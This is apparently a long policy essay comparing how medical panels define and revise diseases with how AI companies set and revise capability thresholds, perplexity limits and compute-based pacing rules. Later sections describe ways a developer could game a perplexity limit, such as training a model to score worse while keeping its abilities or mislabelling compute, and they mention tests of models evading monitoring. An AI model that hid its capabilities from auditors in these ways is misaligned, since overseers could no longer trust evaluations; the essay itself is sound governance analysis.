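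The number of known cases also depends on who reports them. Anthropic discovered both of the 2025 cases through its own investigations. Companies that monitor their services more closely will find more misuse, and nobody monitors an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. If the companies with the most capable models also monitored them best, the threshold would look more predictive than it is. Cases should therefore come from police, insurers and the firms that help victims recover, while AI companies supply figures on use.

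Ordinary use is also an imperfect comparison, because criminals may choose models for their price or lack of restrictions. Researchers could instead compare successful and failed attacks in which the attackers used AI. If attackers used models above the threshold in 33% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones, researchers would need about 170 of each to detect the difference. Failed attacks are harder to find, since many victims never notice them, but this comparison would include only people trying to break in.

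A ratio clearly above 1 would be the first evidence that a capability threshold predicts real harm, though only for common cybercrime. A ratio near 1 would be hard to interpret unless the researchers had also measured how much misuse the safeguards stopped. Without that measurement, a panel should not relax the threshold because of the result, or it could repeat the pneumonia program's mistake about asthma.

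## Revising a definition

Medical panels have revised the definitions of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) and sepsis every 10 to 18 years. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years. Frequent revision lets a company fix mistakes quickly, but outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is below a threshold only because the company raised the threshold.

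### Why medicine revised two definitions

| Definition | Main change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 1991 | Infection plus two of four signs of inflammation | Researchers needed common terms |
| Sepsis, 2001 | A longer list of possible signs | The four signs were too common, but no better rule had evidence behind it |
| Sepsis, 2016 | Infection plus failing organs | New data from hospital records |
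| ARDS, 1994 | First definition shared by American and European specialists | Researchers needed common terms |
| ARDS, 2012 | Minimum ventilator pressure, a one-week limit on onset and three grades of severity | Known faults, checked against patient data |
| ARDS, 2024 | Patients no longer need a ventilator, an arterial blood test or an X-ray | New technology, and hospitals without equipment |

The 2001 sepsis panel kept the four signs for lack of a better rule. By 2016, electronic hospital records let researchers compare the alternatives.

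New technology created a different problem for the definition of ARDS. The 2012 Berlin Definition covers only patients on a ventilator or a pressurised mask. Many hospitals have since adopted high-flow oxygen, which is warmed, moistened and delivered through the nose, and now use it for some patients who would once have needed a ventilator. Two equally ill patients could therefore get different diagnoses because their doctors chose different treatments. The 2024 definition includes patients who receive at least 30 litres of high-flow oxygen a minute. When Sathe and colleagues made a similar change in their COVID-19 study, the number of patients counted as having ARDS rose from 171 to 219, and the definition predicted death about as well as before.

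Other hospitals could not apply the Berlin Definition at all. In a study published in 2016, researchers at a hospital in Kigali, Rwanda, found no patients who met it, because ventilators and arterial blood tests were scarce. When they adapted the criteria to the hospital's equipment, 42 of 1,046 patients met them, and half of those patients died.

The 2024 definition lets doctors use ultrasound instead of an X-ray, and a pulse oximeter instead of a blood test. An oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen through the skin. Doctors divide its reading by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, so a reading of 90% on 40% oxygen gives 225 (90 ÷ 0.4), well below the cut-off of 315. Oximeters are cheaper than blood tests, but in a 2020 American study they missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

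A definition of an AI capability threshold can also require evidence that some assessors cannot collect. For example, a small government institute could not run a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices. A panel could accept a cheaper test, as long as assessors state which test they used for each verdict.

In October 2025, researchers published SOFA-2, an updated version of the organ failure score that the 2016 sepsis definition relies on. They used data from more than three million intensive care patients and took account of treatments that were rare or unavailable when doctors designed the original score in the 1990s. A hospital that switches to SOFA-2 could diagnose sepsis in different patients even though the definition's wording hasn't changed.

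A definition can also come to cover more cases without any formal decision. *Widening Disease Definitions* gives the example of three-dimensional mammograms, which raised the share of screened women found to have breast cancer from 0.64% to 0.88%. Some of the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms. Autism diagnoses among American eight-year-olds rose from 0.67% in 2000 to 1.85% in 2016. The difference in symptoms between autistic children and others shrank over a similar period, so doctors had probably begun to diagnose milder cases. Similarly, a better test harness could cause more AI models to cross a capability threshold even if the threshold's wording had not changed.

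### The Will Rogers effect

Changing a definition can make patients appear to do better when their outcomes haven't changed. Suppose a panel widens a definition, which reclassifies 100 borderline patients as cases, and 20% of them die.

| | Cases | Deaths among cases | Non-cases | Deaths among non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 100 | 40 (40%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |
| New definition | 200 | 60 (30%) | 900 | 18 (2.0%) |

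Mortality falls in both groups, although the same 78 people die. The borderline patients were sicker than the average non-case but less sick than the average case, so counting them as cases lowers both rates. Narrowing the definition again would raise both.

A 1985 study of lung cancer named the Will Rogers effect after an American comedian credited with a joke about people who left Oklahoma for California and raised the average intelligence of both states. Newer scans had revealed small tumours that doctors would previously have missed, so doctors reclassified some patients from an early stage to a later one. Survival appeared to improve at every stage. But when the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the scans did not affect, survival had barely changed.

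The lower death rate also means that drug trials need more patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug prevents a quarter of deaths, a trial would need about 350 patients in each group under the old definition and about 540 under the new one. Recruitment might still be quicker, because twice as many patients would qualify.

An AI company could make a similar mistake. If it lowers a threshold, moderately risky models move above it, and the average misuse per model can fall in both the group above the threshold and the group below it. The company might credit its safeguards for a drop that came entirely from the new threshold.

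Researchers can correct for this if they have kept the original measurements. A hospital can apply a new cut-off to old cases if it recorded every patient's oxygen ratio, but not if it recorded only "ARDS" or "not ARDS". AI developers would similarly need to keep scores and transcripts as well as verdicts.

### A checklist for changing a definition

Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) wrote a checklist, *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, because panels had no guidance on what to consider before changing a disease definition. Like Moynihan and colleagues, they worried that panels often widen definitions without weighing the possible harm. One co-author, the psychiatrist Allen Frances, had criticised the DSM-5 field trials.

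The checklist's eight questions cover what has changed, how many people the change affects, what prompted it, how well the new definition predicts outcomes, how reliable and accurate the definition is, its benefits, its harms, and the balance between them. The Conversation's *How to rein in the widening disease definitions* describes the checklist as a short, common-sense list for panels to work through before they decide.

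The question about numbers matters because a small change in a cut-off can affect millions of people. In American survey data from 2017–2020, 14% of adults had a systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) of at least 140, and 27% had a reading of at least 130. The question about benefits can show that a definition selects the wrong people. In *How Will Patients Benefit From Redefining Obesity?*, Sharma (2017) pointed out that some people above the usual weight cut-off have no related health problems and would not necessarily benefit from treatment.

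Doust and colleagues illustrated the checklist with diabetes in pregnancy and asked panels to pilot it. Other researchers later applied it to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The DSM-5 had raised the age by which symptoms must appear, from 7 to 12, and dropped the requirement that they cause impairment by that age. *A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* found only limited evidence for raising the age, much of it at high risk of bias, and no research to support dropping the impairment requirement. Some information about the committee's reasoning was no longer publicly available.

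The same questions apply to an AI threshold. Until May 2026, Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The company then replaced that criterion with a test of whether a model can substitute for a rare specialist.

| Question | Answer for the May 2026 revision |
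|---|---|
| What changed? | The model must replace a specialist, but the weapon need only match COVID-19 |
| How many models does it affect? | The policy's changelog gives no number |
| What prompted it? | Many existing models met the old wording if read literally |
| Does it predict outcomes better? | Nobody can check, because no such attack has occurred |
| Is it more reliable? | Nobody has published a test, but the team, baseline year and number of specialists are clearer |
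| What are the benefits? | Fewer false alarms about models that add little danger |
| What are the harms? | It may miss a model that greatly speeds up a specialist's work without replacing the specialist |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The changelog gives no estimate |

Anthropic called this revision a clarification in its safety document for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes. The company believed that its earlier reasons for judging models to be below the old threshold would also apply to the new one. That is true of arguments about expertise, since a model that cannot significantly help a team cannot replace its specialist either, but not of every argument about scale. If a company had cleared a model because it could help only with a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, that argument would fail under the new wording.

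The new wording has not weakened protection so far. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but added safeguards against such weapons anyway. The post proposes intermediate warning levels, so that outsiders can see why a company acts before a model reaches the threshold.

### Anthropic's nine versions

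No other AI company has documented its revisions as thoroughly. Anthropic lists every version in a changelog, usually with reasons.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Turned the self-replication threshold into a checkpoint and replaced fixed tests with an argued case |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
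| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the automated research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the company's oversight trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the novel-weapons threshold |
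| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reworded the automated research threshold and required the company to disclose redactions |

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. The company had chosen this threshold provisionally while it learned more about the threats. In 2024 it concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would lead to further testing and faster preparation if a model reached it.

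The 2024 version also changed how Anthropic tested models. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests specified in advance. It said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new rule puts the burden of proof on Anthropic but also lets it choose the evidence.

Anthropic relaxed some of the rules it had failed to follow, though the changes may be sensible. In its 2024 review, it reported finishing its latest tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also promised warnings early enough to allow for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. It admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to provide that safety margin, and it dropped the figure because nobody could yet predict such margins reliably.

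### Reasons for the 2026 rewrite

By 2026, Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that it could not meet some of the highest security standards without their help.

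Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to pause for years if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Waiting to revise the policy until a model was about to cross a threshold would have prolonged this pressure and, in Karnofsky's view, sent a worse signal to competitors.

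GovAI's reviewers at first criticised Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, especially the loss of the pause commitment, but came to see it more favourably. They judged it better for the company to admit the policy's limits than to leave in promises it would not keep. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explaining why.

### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

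Critics have objected to Anthropic's revisions of its safety policy since 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the second version was "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous", and that the company had substantially changed a risk threshold without explaining why. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped its promise to define the next safety level before reaching the current one. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to its later revisions.

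The timing of some changes supports the critics. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by defeating the model's filters. Karnofsky later gave another reason, which does not appear in the changelog, that protecting against technically skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true.

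Similarly, the February 2026 rewrite removed Anthropic's lower threshold for automated research two weeks after the company said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed that threshold.

Timing alone is weak evidence, however, because people often discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it. Critics can also misread a change. In the discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, one critic withdrew an accusation that the company had moved a warning line. The critic had concluded that Anthropic never clearly adopted the original figure as a warning line, but still thought the company had either used a poor test or changed its view of the test's difficulty without saying so.

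There is also evidence against the charge. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its automated research threshold, which it had reworded three times that year (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). This fits Karnofsky's argument that a company will find it easier to admit crossing a threshold if the consequences are less severe. A simpler possible explanation is that the evidence had become too strong to deny.

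### Telling a correction from a retreat

Outsiders can judge a revision better if the company has said in advance what would prompt one. An unscheduled change just before a release would then stand out, and the company would have to explain it. A policy might require a review every January, or whenever the best models score above 90% on a test the policy relies on. In 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds each time it moved to a new set of safeguards.

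The company should also apply the old and new definitions to the same models. Suppose it rewords a threshold and rechecks its last ten models along with the one it is about to release. If the new wording moves two older models above the threshold and one below it, the company has probably corrected a general fault in the definition. If only the unreleased model changes classification, dropping below the threshold, outsiders have good reason to suspect that the company has weakened its standard. Medical panels can make this comparison with old patient records. AI companies can use stored results if only the wording has changed, but they need to run the older models again if the test is new.

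Finally, the company should publish its reasons for changing a threshold before it tests the next model, so that the result cannot influence them. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders little or no time to object. A stricter rule could apply a looser threshold only to models whose testing begins at least 60 days after publication. A company could still tighten a threshold immediately, because waiting might leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

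Some revisions tighten a definition in some ways and loosen it in others, as with the novel-weapons threshold. In these cases, the company could apply both the old and new wordings during the 60 days and treat a model as over the threshold if it met either one.

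## How committee definitions fail in use

Even a definition with sensible criteria that a panel has tested and revised can cause problems once hospitals, insurers or regulators use it. They may write it into a rule that is hard to change, or use it for a decision the panel never considered. If payments depend on the definition, people may change what they record. Another panel may also define the same condition differently.

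### A payment rule built on old sepsis criteria

In October 2015, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, introduced a measure of sepsis care called SEP-1. Hospitals that did not report their results lost part of their annual payment increase. The measure lists steps such as testing lactate, taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics within three hours. Staff comply only if they complete every step that applies to the patient. If they complete each of seven steps 95% of the time and lapses are independent, they will comply for about 70% of patients.

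SEP-1 identifies patients by the older definition of sepsis, which is based on the SIRS signs. If a patient with sepsis also has a failing organ, the diagnosis is severe sepsis, as *Improving Compliance with the CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle* explains. Four months after the measure began, the Sepsis-3 panel dropped both the SIRS signs and the category of "severe sepsis", but CMS kept them. A patient with an infection, failing kidneys and only one SIRS sign could therefore have sepsis under the new definition but fall outside SEP-1, unless a doctor wrote "severe sepsis" in the record.

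CMS later added SEP-1 to a programme that adjusts hospitals' payments according to performance. Results from 2024 affected payments from October 2025, more than nine years after the panel replaced the criteria.

The best evidence suggests that SEP-1 changed what doctors did but not how many patients died. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* (Rhee, Yu and colleagues, 2021) followed 117,510 adults with suspected sepsis at 114 American hospitals from 2013 to 2017. Lactate testing jumped when the measure began. Broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising and kept rising at the same pace. About 20% of patients died in hospital or left for hospice care, both before and after the measure began.

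In a 2022 study of Medicare patients, Townsend and colleagues found that 21.8% of patients whose care complied with SEP-1 died within 30 days, against 27.5% of matched patients whose care did not. Differences between the patients could produce such a gap even if the measure did nothing. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 15% of them die, while another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and 30% die, whether or not staff complete the SEP-1 steps. If staff complete the steps for 70% of the obvious cases and 30% of the confusing ones, 19.5% of the patients who receive all the steps will die, against 25.5% of the rest.

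| Care | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 700 | 300 | 195 of 1,000 (19.5%) |
| Did not comply | 300 | 700 | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) |

The six-point gap comes entirely from the mix of patients. Townsend and colleagues matched patients on many characteristics, but billing and quality records contain little information about how clear a patient's symptoms were on arrival.

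Rhee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing periods instead of patients. But many hospitals already had sepsis programmes before October 2015, which would have left less room for improvement. Mandatory sepsis care may also work better in another form. New York State required hospitals to adopt sepsis protocols in 2013 but let them write their own. Kahn and colleagues (2019) found that the sepsis death rate there later fell by about three percentage points more than expected from the trend in comparison states.

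California's SB 53 has a similar problem. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as the act does, those models would be exempt from the act's requirement to publish a report on each new frontier model. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold must still publish a safety framework. Starting in 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

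### A score for predicting death, used for screening

Researchers developed qSOFA, a bedside score based on three signs, to predict death among patients with a suspected infection. The score needs no laboratory test, and ambulance services soon adopted it, according to *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata*. Ambulance services and many emergency departments used it to screen for sepsis.

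A doctor predicting which patients may die can wait for signs of collapse, but screening is meant to find patients before they collapse. *Poor performance of quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score in predicting severe sepsis and mortality* tested qSOFA on patients admitted with an infection through an emergency department. The score caught 32% of those who had severe sepsis on arrival, so a hospital relying on it alone would have missed the other 68%.

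*Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes a combined analysis of ten studies with 229,480 patients, in which the qSOFA score predicted deaths in hospital better than the SIRS signs did. In the same analysis, the SIRS signs were more sensitive and better for diagnosing sepsis. A hospital that read only the results on deaths could reasonably have concluded that qSOFA was the better tool.

The Sepsis-3 panel bears some responsibility. *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis* quotes the panel's advice that a positive score (2 or more) should "prompt consideration of possible infection". That advice does not imply that a patient with a lower score is safe. Among emergency patients with a suspected infection and a score below 2, 7% went on to develop sepsis.

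In 2021, five years after the panel introduced qSOFA, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, recommended against using it as a single screening tool (*The prognostic utility of prehospital qSOFA in addition to emergency department qSOFA*). Later guidelines have not replaced it with another single score. The 2025 German guideline recommends structured screening without a fixed tool, and the campaign's 2026 guideline still combines several methods (*The evolution of sepsis care*).

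### Perplexity as a limit on AI

AI companies are now debating whether to turn a research measure into a safety limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A developer runs the model on text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

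log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and perplexity is e raised to that power. If a model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be 1.04 and its perplexity 2.8. It was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better.

OpenAI bases its case on the abilities that appeared as its models' loss fell. Kanchwala gives the figures, measured on OpenAI's own data, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

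| Log-perplexity | Abilities OpenAI observed |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known |

Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, after which a further limit would follow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed agreed limits.

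OpenAI's data also suggest that the matter is urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At these rates, a drop of 0.1 used to take about four and a half years and now takes less than eight months.

Perplexity is a more consistent measure than a phrase such as "significantly help", because two assessors with the same model and the same text will get the same number. But the number has no fixed relation to danger. Pachocki accepts that it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A panel that set a limit of 0.70 would do so because OpenAI's models had not yet gone beyond it.

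Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, but objected that a limit based on loss ignores the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal reports the figures behind this objection. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

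| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three Anthropic models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss shows roughly the least a model can do but not the most. A low loss is therefore a reason to worry about a model, but a high loss does not rule out danger, just as a negative qSOFA does not rule out sepsis.

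Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. A perplexity limit would therefore miss about 52% of this progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies, especially if a limit pushed them to focus entirely on later training.

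凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan also objects to restricting pretraining because he thinks companies would do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures undermine a limit based on loss alone, but they do less damage to Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. They also come from a period when reinforcement learning drove most of the progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then dropped sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. A perplexity limit would have done little to slow progress in 2024, but it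 might slow the kind of progress OpenAI has made in 2026.

### What hospitals record, and why

Researchers often count sepsis cases from hospital billing codes, which are cheap to collect and cover whole countries. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* describes two pressures on coding. Awareness campaigns lead doctors and coders to look harder for sepsis, and insurers pay more for sicker patients. The counts can change without anyone lying, because a coder who once wrote "pneumonia" may now correctly add "sepsis".

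Chanu Rhee, who led the SEP-1 study, had earlier measured the effect in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (2017). Rhee's team counted sepsis cases at 409 hospitals from 2009 to 2014, once from billing codes and once from clinical records, where they looked for blood cultures, several days of antibiotics and signs of a failing organ.

| Average change per year | Billing codes | Clinical records |
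|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died or left for hospice care | −4.5% | −1.3% |

The +0.6% and −1.3% changes could both be due to chance. Over five years, sepsis appeared to become 63% more common when measured by codes, but 3% more common when measured by clinical records. The codes also made treatment look more successful than it was, because coders added milder cases and the average patient with a sepsis code became less ill. This is another example of the Will Rogers effect.

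Billing codes can also drift the other way. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* covers 2009 to 2018, when sepsis rose by 2.8% a year in clinical records but fell by 4.0% a year under the codes that name sepsis explicitly, so payment cannot explain every distortion. These codes also miss most cases. In *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*, reviewers of patients' records found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019, while explicit codes recorded it in 1.0%.

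Clinical records are harder to influence, but policy can still change them. SEP-1 made doctors order more lactate tests, so any definition that counts raised lactate would have found more cases after 2015 even if patients were no sicker.

### How companies could change the number

An AI company under a perplexity limit would gain by recording a worse score, much as a hospital usually gains by recording more illness. Kaplan argues that a company could change its training, at almost no cost, to raise a model's loss without weakening the model.

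Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite as soon as the test text contains one. An auditor would notice that, but a milder version might pass. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and the company trains it to give one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million. Its new score would be

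0.995 × 0.76 + 0.005 × 13.8 ≈ 0.83

The change moves the model from below 0.8, where OpenAI saw major advances in cybersecurity, to above 0.8. The model could still be as good at breaking into computers as before.

Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. Larsen and colleagues mention a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or changes how it splits text into tokens. Either change might raise the score, and a company could have good technical reasons for both. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to see whether the company had hidden some of the model's ability.

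Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit anyway. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses, and they argue that companies could start with an imperfect standard and amend it. SEP-1 gives reason to doubt that the amendments would follow, because CMS had years to amend its criteria and a ready replacement. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit barred their use, and could then catch up very quickly if it were lifted. Thieves could also take the unused methods.

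### Defining "capabilities activities"

Another way to slow AI development is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. That requires a definition of which work counts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed one on 17 November. They set three conditions for it:

- Cutting the computing power spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
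- This should remain true even if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the definition.
- Reasonable experts should largely agree on how to classify an activity.

Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does, meets all three. They reject it because companies would then have no reason to use their remaining computing power for safety, and because customers' access to models has its own benefits. However, a company can move work into any category that is exempt. If assessors struggle to apply the definition, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

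They also say openly that they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that use little computing power as negligible, which makes the definition easier to apply, though a small experiment can produce an important idea.

Experts need to agree only on the label, not on whether the work really makes models more capable. Psychiatrists similarly settled for agreement when they wrote criteria that different clinicians could apply consistently, and their field trials showed that even this is hard. A reliability trial could test the condition by having experts label sample project descriptions.

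Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a limit on capabilities research could work. Companies would log all their computing, sort it by type and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply, and they list misclassified work among the ways to evade the limit. Misclassification can happen without deliberate deception, because work that makes a model better at following safety instructions may also make it better at following every other instruction.

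One proposal is for each disclosure to describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. A sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time if 10% of that computing power were mislabelled, and about 45% of the time if 2% were. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was mislabelled.

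Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research might actually be using 26%, nearly a third more.

### Many definitions of one illness

Chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis, causes months or years of severe exhaustion. It has no diagnostic test, and panels have disagreed about which symptoms are essential. In a 2014 review, Brurberg and colleagues counted 20 definitions. The next year, an Institute of Medicine panel added another, along with a new name that few people adopted.

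The definitions pick out very different numbers of people. Nacul and colleagues (2011) applied three of them to patients of general practices in England serving about 143,000 adults.

| Definition | Prevalence | People per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American criteria, 1994 | 0.19% | 190 |
| Canadian criteria, 2003 | 0.11% | 110 |
| Epidemiological Case Definition | 0.03% | 30 |

The population and the doctors were the same, so the definitions account for the sixfold difference. The American criteria require long-lasting fatigue and any four of eight other symptoms. The Canadian criteria require that patients get worse after exertion, which many specialists consider the illness's most distinctive feature.

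Estimates vary even more between studies. Researchers using the 1994 criteria in Wichita, Kansas, estimated the prevalence of chronic fatigue syndrome at 0.24%. In 2007, researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a newer version in Georgia and estimated 2.54%. They had also searched more widely for patients, so the change in wording does not explain the whole difference. But Jason and colleagues (2009) found that 14 of 37 people who had major depression but no diagnosis of chronic fatigue syndrome met the newer criteria.

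These differences affected treatment. The British "Oxford" criteria of 1991 require disabling fatigue but not the worsening after exertion, and several trials of exercise therapy used them to recruit patients. In 2016, reviewers working for the US government repeated their analysis without the Oxford trials and no longer had enough evidence to say that gradually increasing exercise helped. Patients who met the stricter definitions had been receiving advice based partly on trials of people who may have had a different illness.

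### Rival yardsticks for AI

Two companies that both report perplexity may not be measuring the same thing. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and Anthropic used its own data and units. According to Faisal, Kaplan cautioned that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

Two models that predict the same text equally well can get different scores if they split it into tokens differently. Suppose the negative log probabilities for a 1,000-character passage add up to 200 for each model. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its loss is 0.8 per token. If the second uses 200 tokens, its loss is 1.0. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.9 per token would stop the first and allow the second. The loss per character is 0.2 for both.

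This part of the problem has a solution. After adjusting for how models split text, Ivanov found that the choice between code, web pages and other text made little difference to the main result. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. Pachocki did not say who would run the tests or decide disputes.

The harder disagreement is about what to limit. Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, METR and outside readers had just reached different conclusions about that speedup. Kaplan also wants external auditors to work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait before using a new model for their own research.

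| Proposal | What it would limit | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Better pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Limit on a capability score | Abilities that benchmarks measure | Abilities that benchmarks miss |
| Limit on capabilities research | Computing power spent on improving models | Ideas that need little computing power |
| Delay before internal use | AI's help with AI research for a set number of days | Training of larger models |

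A company could obey any one of these limits while breaking another. The panels that defined chronic fatigue syndrome agreed that they were describing one illness, but the AI proposals differ on where the danger lies: in what a model has learned, what it can do, how much effort goes into the next model, or who does the research. A shared test set would make perplexity scores comparable, but a panel would have to choose among those ideas before it could know whether perplexity was the right measure.
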